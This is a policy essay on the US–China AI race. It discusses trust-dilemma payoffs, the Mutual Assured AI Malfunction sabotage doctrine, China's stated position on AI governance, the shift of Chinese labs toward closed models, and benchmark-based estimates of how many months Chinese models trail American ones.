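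A race could damage the liberal democracy that most people who want America to win say they want to protect. An AI system that could overpower China could also overpower the rest of the United States. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, could carry out a coup that nobody else could resist. A race would also push the system's developers to work quickly and in secret, leaving courts, Congress and voters less opportunity to set limits.

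To benefit from winning the race, a country would have to avoid war, keep control of the AI system and then keep its own government intact. Grace (2026) makes the related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs for each country, where a higher number means a better result.

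| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10 for each | America 0, China 2 |
| **America races** | America 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

America's payoff is 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if only America races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only China races. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, America's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

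The result depends on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, America would do better by racing no matter what China did. Many supporters of a race see the situation roughly this way, as a prisoner's dilemma. They disagree with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether winning would be better than nobody racing.

Katzke and Futerman also accept that a country that doesn't trust its rival may rationally build superintelligence. In their example, America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back. America considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Under the same assumptions, a treaty that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

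Such a treaty would be harder to check than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They say that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, partly because it would need the largest data centres. But the leading labs train their most capable models to sell them, so a suspected superintelligence project could also be a company's next product. Katzke and Futerman admit that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many smaller sites. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

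### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect countries to attack a rival's AI project, but they think the threat could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with a covert cyberattack that ruins a training run and go as far as bombing a data centre. Hendrycks et al. argue that sabotage is fairly easy, so no country can expect to finish such a bid, and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

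Hendrycks and his co-authors still want America to compete. They also recommend using AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces, and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue groups. One of them, Alexandr Wang, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement two months earlier to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". But if they are right about sabotage, a very large lead is dangerous. A country 24 months ahead and pulling away might look to its rival as though it were about to bid for dominance, even if it planned to use the time for testing.

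Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or America would attack the other's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not destroy a whole programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger because the two countries could already go to war over it.

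An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the first country to deploy AGI wins everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The threat of sabotage would then not produce a stalemate.

Supporters of a lead have a strong reply to both the Manhattan Trap and MAIM. They don't expect one side to win suddenly and for good. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that keeping a general technological advantage is different from racing to superintelligence. If power comes gradually, China has less reason to launch a desperate attack. According to another Lowy Institute article, neither country is likely to keep superintelligence to itself for long, because Chinese labs would probably follow closely.

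This reply makes a lead sound safer by making it sound less valuable. Amodei's comparison of medieval swordsmen with Marines describes an advantage that China would be desperate to prevent, and in Anthropic's preferred scenario the gap keeps growing as AI does more of the research. When supporters describe a lead as more decisive, they give China more reason to interfere with it. The reply also doesn't address two of the three dangers. America could lose control of its own system, or a few Americans could use it to seize power, even if China did nothing. Amodei takes the first danger seriously in proposing to slow down, while Trump's policy of keeping the whole lead does not account for it.

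### Why no lead may feel large enough

Qian's argument is political and psychological. She points out that Chinese models consistently trailed American ones over the past year, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. Members of Trump's cabinet have sounded both confident and alarmed. In clips played in June on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and Doug Burgum said that America could not lose the "AI arms race". Less than three months later, Bessent warned that there would be no day after tomorrow if China won.

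She thinks people look past the models and worry about everything else China might be good at. She calls these worries the "but China" bundle. Three of them are about what labs need to build AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about what happens to models once they are built (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models and the adoption of AI across the economy).

| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's answer | Figures she gives |
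|---|---|---|
| Talent: China has many science graduates, and some well-known researchers have returned from America | Most Chinese researchers in America stay there, and American labs offer better pay and more computing power | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025; Chinese labs pay about one-eighth as much |
| Electricity: China generates about twice as much as America | Chinese labs are short of advanced chips and memory, and extra power can't replace them | Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity |
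| Data: the Chinese state collects a great deal through surveillance and treats data as a national asset | Both countries' labs begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet, and recent gains come increasingly from later stages of training | Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content; the later stages used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and a projected 55% by late 2026 |

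Qian's figures on talent are the most useful. They show that the return of a few famous researchers is not a sign of a general exodus. But they leave out researchers who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek is the usual example of how good those researchers can be. Qian notes that DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But it had already come close to the best American models with R1 that January, so its small size is not very reassuring.

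The electricity figures support her conclusion less well than the estimates that America has 9 to 16 times as much AI computing power as China. She says that China generates less electricity per person than America, for example, but a data centre needs enough power at one site, whatever the national average. On data, the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates of training compute at two American companies are a good reason to think that huge amounts of raw text matter less than they used to. They don't show how good the specialised data at Chinese labs is, though Qian says that the industry producing it in China is still at a very early stage.

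According to Qian, the other three worries share the reasoning that America is good at frontier models and China is good at something else, so a slowdown would take away America's only advantage. Her general objection is that people treat Chinese plans as achievements and generalize from single examples, and that many of China's supposed advantages have little to do with progress in frontier models.

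Many analysts share these worries. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) says that Beijing wants influence through cheap, open systems that other countries can easily adopt. Williams's *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to such systems. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) says that Washington is overlooking a second race, to get AI into use, and that African developers choose models for practical reasons such as price and access. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models built from them by others.

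Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one programmer can download a model many times and never run it. Chinese companies have also earned little from their models' popularity, as the OpenRouter figures show. For now, this answers the worry about commercialisation fairly well, but the worry about influence remains, because a model that people use for free can still become a standard. According to an article in Just Security, the country whose models become the world's building blocks will have lasting power over standards and security. But even if China is winning that contest, it isn't clear that a few months of slower progress on American frontier models would change the result, because price is a large part of the Chinese models' appeal.

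Amodei could reply to Qian that his rule lets companies use part of any lead they have, so nobody has to feel safe first. Her evidence that Washington will never be satisfied comes largely from conversations on one trip, and the people she met may not be the ones who decide.

The reply works for Amodei's own plan, but he doesn't control American policy, and Trump and Bessent can accept his case for tighter chip controls and ignore the rest. Amodei's rule also only limits how much companies can slow down, so that they don't fall behind. It doesn't set a lead at which they would have to start slowing down.

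## How Chinese officials and labs see the contest

Chinese officials say in public that every country has a right to develop AI and that the United States is obstructing it. They describe open-weight models as something China offers the world and American chip controls as a blockade. The heads of Chinese labs talk more about chips and money, and several say they want to build AGI.

### Beijing's stated position

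In October 2023, a year after the first American chip controls, the Chinese foreign ministry set out the government's position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative*. It said that every country should have the same right to build and use AI, regardless of its size, power or "social system". That principle is incompatible with a plan like Amodei's, in which democracies would share chips and deny them to authoritarian rivals. The ministry also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which fits the chip controls, though it did not name them. It asked for AI to be available to the public on open-source terms and to remain under human control.

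Suppose a hospital in Laos wants software that reads X-rays and writes reports in Lao. In Beijing's view, the hospital should be able to download a capable model and adapt it, whatever Washington thinks of the Laotian government.

China repeated these ideas in its 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, which called for cross-border open-source communities and fewer technology barriers. But the plan promised an open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". That wording would let the government withhold China's best models later by declaring them sensitive.

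*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, is the most authoritative recent statement of the official Chinese view. Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to any country placing its own security above that of others. He warned that rich countries would create a new historical injustice if they kept AI to themselves.

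Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and AI centres run with regional groups such as the African Union. The day before, delegates from 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to MGR Online's *สี จิ้นผิง จับมือ 29 ประเทศตั้งองค์กรความร่วมมือ AI โลก*.

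Also that day, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, about a claim in The Economist that Chinese open-source AI is a trap. Lin replied that China opposes "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade", according to the ministry's transcript of its *Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*. He did not respond to the claim itself.

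### The reply to Amodei

Chinese officials and state newspapers answered Amodei's September 2026 essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, as reported in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper also argued that shutting China out of AI research would make people more likely to lose control of the technology, as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

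The best of these replies concerns the order of Amodei's steps. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China to cooperate on a worldwide slowdown while also restricting its access to chips, computing power and models. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's forecast that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why China should help enforce a slowdown that first leaves it further behind. Anthropic thinks a larger American lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate, but it could also persuade Beijing to finish building its own chip industry before agreeing to anything.

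China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, compared Amodei's plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list, and added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's plan ends with an agreement with China, although companies in democracies would already have chosen the safety standards by then.

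Other critics questioned Amodei's motives, much as David Sacks had in Washington. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts think Amodei and the American officials who reject a slowdown share the aim of containing China. Both do want to keep the American lead, but whether American labs slow down still matters a good deal to China if a badly controlled American system could cause damage there.

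People's Daily belongs to the Communist Party and Global Times belongs to People's Daily, so their choice of experts is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think. The official line still acknowledged the dangers. China Daily asked the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

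### What the heads of the labs say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌) in July 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. He said the obstacle was the American ban on advanced chips, since money had never been a problem. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. In total, they needed four times as much. If he was right, the chip controls restricted labs that already needed more chips than their foreign rivals.

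Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that the real difference between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, and that China could not remain a follower forever. His reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models had little to do with the state. He thought that secrecy protects a lab only briefly, because others catch up, and that publishing good work earns respect and attracts talented people.

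Researchers from three other companies discussed the gap at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, who then led the Qwen models at Alibaba, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years. He said American labs could devote a great deal of computing power to research on next-generation models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve existing customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI and become chief AI scientist at Tencent, was more hopeful, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce any method that others have shown to work. He thought that to lead, China would also need better chipmaking and more researchers willing to bet on unproven ideas.

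The Chinese government sounded more confident that summer. On 27 July, answering American accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, the commerce ministry cited the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases and said that some Chinese models were already world-leading (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Timing explains part of the difference, since Kimi K3 did not exist in January. But the ministry was also defending Chinese companies against sanctions. Tang's pessimism deserves more weight because he was speaking days after Zhipu's stock market listing, when he had good reason to reassure investors, although lab executives who want more chips also have a reason to talk about shortages.

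### "AI Plus" and general AI

Critics of the race framing cite the AI+ Initiative, also called "AI Plus", an adoption plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. A camera that spots faulty parts on a production line would count towards such a plan, and building one doesn't require AGI. According to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan*, adoption in major Chinese industries had passed 80% by July 2026. That figure is hard to interpret without a definition of adoption, because a firm with one chatbot and a firm with a fully automated factory could both count as adopters.

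Di Dongsheng, a Chinese professor of international relations, contrasts China's plan with the American pursuit of AGI, which he compares to a quest for divine enlightenment (*China's AI Strategy*). He expects the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble, while China earns steady returns from specialised systems. Fortune (2026) carried a similar argument, that China aims to industrialise the use of AI rather than win the frontier model race.

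Di still describes a contest. He wants China to use state subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early on. He compares this to Mao's strategy of winning the countryside first, then surrounding the cities. In her introduction to his essay, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes that Xi's belief that AI can fix the country's problems is "no less messianic" than the American belief in superintelligence.

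There is also some direct evidence of official interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so the statement is weaker evidence of interest in AGI than its English translation suggests. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, was clearer in September 2025, when he said that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence. By then Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

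The two sides disagree partly because one is describing China's labs and the other its government. Several Chinese labs are trying to build AGI, and the government lets them and praises their results. There is no public evidence that Beijing has made AGI a national goal, with a deadline and enough chips to meet it. Its plan for AI adoption doesn't rule out such a goal later, because the data centres that run AI for factories can also train larger models.

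### Does being behind explain these views?

Much of what Beijing asks for would suit any country that was behind. Free models win users who might not pay for a second-best product, relaxed rules on distillation let a lab learn from stronger rivals, and shared governance gives a country influence over technology in which others lead. If being behind is the main reason for these positions, Chinese labs will probably close their models as they catch up, and officials will probably become less keen on sharing.

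Some of the labs have begun to. The table shows what five of them had done by September 2026, based mainly on *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* and Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

| Company | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its strongest, including Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max | Smaller ones, such as Qwen3.6-27B |
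| ByteDance | Its top models | None of its top models |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5-Turbo | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 Flash |
| DeepSeek | None of its main models | V4 |
| Moonshot | None of its main models | Kimi K3 |

Alibaba fits the prediction well. It published the weights of Qwen3-Omni but kept version 3.5 closed. It also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, which was the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out. Moonshot does not fit, because it published the weights of Kimi K3 when the model ranked third in the world. ByteDance doesn't fit either. According to Taipei Times (2026), it has always kept its models closed, including in the years when Chinese labs were furthest behind.

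Revenue is a more direct explanation for Alibaba's choice. If Alibaba published its best model, other cloud companies could sell access to it within hours, as they did with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash. A person familiar with the company told the Financial Times that Zhou, the executive in charge, would align model development with Alibaba's cloud business and revenue goals (*China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*). ChinaTalk also says Chinese labs are closing models because they need to make money. Zhipu and MiniMax now have shareholders to satisfy, and charging for a closed model is one way to escape a price war.

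Alibaba gave a narrower explanation, saying that developers had downloaded the Omni models less than its others, Digital Today reported. Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng said that the priority was always a flagship model with the best performance, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not urgent. Size may also be a factor. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* notes that the strongest models are becoming too large for most people to run on their own hardware, which makes publishing them less useful. But Moonshot published Kimi K3, which is also too large for an ordinary computer.

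None of these companies has announced that it will stop making open releases. Alibaba has published more than 460 models, and people downloaded them over 3 billion times in the six months to August 2026, as Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg.

Being behind in chips may explain the table better than being behind in models. Fortune's article lists limited computing power, scarce capital and a small domestic profit pool as the reasons Chinese firms rely on open source. A lab with few chips can't serve customers around the world, but if it publishes its model's weights, companies with spare chips will run the model for it. DeepSeek and Moonshot are in that position. Alibaba and ByteDance, the two that keep their best models closed, have large data centre businesses. Five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Zhipu publishes some models and keeps others closed. But if the pattern is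 real, American chip controls are one reason Chinese labs give their models away.

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open. Its three unnamed sources said the limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Officials also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The government seems to be growing more protective as Chinese companies develop more valuable technology. Policy analysts in Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, expected tighter rules because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were quickly catching up with the frontier.

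Fear of misuse could produce the same policy. Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding security bugs, had added to officials' concern. A government that published a model like that would be helping people attack its own systems, whether it was ahead or behind in the race.

Since the meetings, Xi has praised open source in Shanghai and Moonshot has published Kimi K3. Graham Webster, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, doubts that this settled anything. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) he notes that Xi followed his line about openness with one about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese regulations routinely call for both. In Transpacifica he argues that Beijing could already stop open releases, and that its not doing so suggests the risks do not yet worry officials enough to act. He attributes Alibaba's closed models to the company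 rather than the government, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu kept publishing theirs.

**Distillation.** The commerce ministry said in July that there was no evidence for the accusations against Chinese labs, and that everyone distils, including American companies that learn from Chinese models. The short interval between American and Chinese releases is a weak defence. It makes it unlikely that a Chinese lab copied the newest American model, but the lab could have spent months learning from the previous one. The comparison with American companies is also uneven, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to train on its outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use theirs to build competing models. The ministry's position suits a country whose labs gain more from learning from foreign models than they lose when others learn from theirs. The July talks about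 technology theft suggest that the position could change.

China's official position on shared governance has hardly changed. Xi's speech in 2026 closely resembles the initiative of 2023, although the estimated gap between Chinese and US labs shrank from years to months in between. This is slight evidence against the idea that China supports shared governance only because it is behind. China has also long argued in other areas of diplomacy for a larger role for the United Nations and for developing countries, and Di's essay shows how offers of cheap AI could win those countries over. Xi may well mean what he says about human control, but in Shanghai he promised training, regional centres and a weather warning system, none of which would require a Chinese lab to delay a model.

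## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Two well-known figures seem to conflict with this range because they describe different things. Stanford University's annual AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% in March, but that compares ratings and doesn't translate easily into months. In November, news outlets reported a forecast that the gap could reach nine months.

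### How to measure a gap in months

The usual method is to score every model on one scale, then find out when an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability that a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with capability *C* should then score

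1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A statistical fit finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known results. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that have not taken exactly the same tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, was somewhere between five and just over eight months behind American models by Epoch AI's scores. Epoch gave it 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly less, at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. American labs therefore passed Kimi's score at some point between those two releases.

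Trend lines avoid this choice. A researcher fits one line to the leading American scores and another to the leading Chinese scores, then measures how many months apart they are. But a fitted line responds slowly when a lab makes a sudden jump. The blogger scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 from early test results and used it with both methods. Matching individual models gave a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend lines gave 6.1.

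The gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out, and grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model replaces it. If a Chinese lab releases a model that is five months behind and no Chinese lab improves on it for four months, the gap reaches nine months. Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the gap across every day. The figures for Kimi K3 describe the gap around its release, so they are likely to be lower than an average over the following months.

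All these methods are backward-looking. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model, and that time can be longer if American labs are improving faster. By scaling01's trend line, Chinese models will reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Elon Musk similarly predicted in June 2026 that China would not match Anthropic's Fable model until the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie of Zhipu replied, "Won't take that long", according to To Vima.

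### The main estimates

From 2023 through 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American.

Epoch AI's update for January to May 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries, since most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. The average gap was only four months, but Epoch AI used a generous rule that counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

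The lag can also be estimated from the average difference in scores, which was 8 points. OpenAI's models have improved by about 14.3 points a year, by scaling01's estimate, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. The four-month figure is therefore weak evidence that China has caught up since 2025. A more recent Epoch AI comparison put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

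Other estimates are in the same range. The table includes one by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It also includes results from two government bodies that test AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain.

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gap | Source |
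|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier, September 2026 | about 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| 80,000 Hours | The best models from each country on dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
| Chris McGuire | The two countries overall, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Froman and McGuire |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | about 8 months | The Decoder |
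| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| CAISI and AISI | Kimi K3 on cyber tasks, July 2026 | about 6 months | Froman and McGuire |

These estimates agree partly because they are not independent. Anyone can use most published benchmarks, so two people who estimate the gap separately may rely on many of the same results.

### Why Stanford found near-parity

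Stanford's 2026 AI Index led to headlines such as Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure behind them comes from Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points in March 2026. An automatic summary on Caixin Global's site gives Claude's rating as 1,503, which puts Dola-Seed at 1,464.

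On the standard formula for such ratings, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in points. For 39 points the result is 0.556, so users would prefer Claude about 56% of the time. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points, which means that users would have preferred it at least 85% of the time. Chinese chatbots have clearly become much better at giving people answers they like.

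But 56% is weak evidence of how the models compare on hard tasks. Suppose users ask 100 questions, and 88 are so easy that both models answer them equally well. The votes on those split 44 to 44. If Claude wins all 12 hard questions, its total is 56. A small lead on Arena could therefore hide a large difference on the few tasks that only the best model can do, such as finding a subtle security bug. Users may also fail to notice when a confident answer to a hard question is wrong.

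Expressing the lead as a percentage makes it look even smaller. Only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged but reduce the 2.7% gap to 1.6%. The percentage gap also hasn't narrowed steadily. According to the same Caixin Global summary, DeepSeek's R1 was only 0.4% behind the best American model in February 2025, compared with the 2.7% gap a year later.

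Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence in October 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and the leading Anthropic model scored 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, so it had narrowed to about 3% on that test. But the Chinese model still fell 18.9 points short of 100, about 14% more than the American model's 16.6. A score gap also tends to shrink as the leader approaches 100, because the leader has less room to improve.

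The measured gap can vary greatly with the choice of test. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out, or 2.9 months by trend lines. By late November, the best Chinese model on the same index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, adding one that measures how often models make things up. Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the new tests, according to Tom's Hardware.

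### What the government testers found

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek, which previewed V4 in April 2026, had described the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released that February and March. That would put DeepSeek at most three months behind. CAISI found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older than V4 Pro. The Decoder reported that in these tests V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was much weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. CAISI concluded that the gap between the two countries was widening.

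CAISI's result is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI tested in private, on questions developers hadn't seen. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, by accident or on purpose. CAISI isn't a neutral party, though. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also writes the rules on chip exports to China.

AISI's results are more favourable to Chinese labs. NDTV reported that AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had estimated a gap of six to ten months, so by its measure the gap was shrinking, whereas CAISI concluded the opposite. The two bodies also differ somewhat on V4 Pro, which CAISI put about eight months behind, perhaps because they used different tasks or compared it with different American models.

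The two bodies tested Kimi K3 together in July. Moonshot had claimed the model performed about as well as the best American models, such as Claude Fable, which was five weeks old. Froman and McGuire note that the joint assessment found Kimi K3 was probably closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The assessment was preliminary and covered only one field, but Britain's involvement makes it harder to dismiss as an argument for American policy.

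Amodei had given a longer estimate in May, saying China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the answer, but Anthropic also knows more than outsiders about what its unreleased models can do. The lower half of his range is consistent with the government tests, which also covered less dangerous skills.

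### The claim of nine months

The November figure comes from a report published on November 25 by The Information, an American technology news site. *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, an account of the report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, attributes the figure to one unnamed source. The source said that an internal estimate at DeepSeek put the current gap at three to six months and warned that it could reach nine months if American labs blocked distillation completely.

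Two days later, Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". The article linked the figure to both the new chip rule and distillation, but DeepSeek's estimate concerned only distillation. DeepSeek's researchers are well placed to know how much they learn from American models, but nobody outside the company can check how they arrived at nine months. If they were right about the current gap, it was no larger than Mozilla had estimated in September.

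Reuters reported on delays at two other Chinese labs in the same week. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but might now delay it until 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Delays like these would widen the gap by a month for every month without a better Chinese model. But smaller models can partly fill the wait. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

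A nine-month gap would be long by recent standards but not extraordinary. The gap in May 2024 was five months longer, and 80,000 Hours notes that David Sacks had already put the American lead at "six to nine months".

### Errors in the estimates

Most estimates use the dates when companies release their models, which understates the American lead. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If a Chinese lab matches that model, counting from the announcement will make the gap six weeks too short. Chinese labs also test models privately, so the error depends on which country's labs wait longer before release. scaling01 thinks American labs do, and that their more thorough safety testing could make the true gap about a month longer than the measured one.

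Training for particular benchmarks has the same effect. A lab that knows which tests customers look at can prepare its model for them. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and suggests that open-weight developers may focus more on the public ones.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and that none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Epoch AI found that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older, on a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath.

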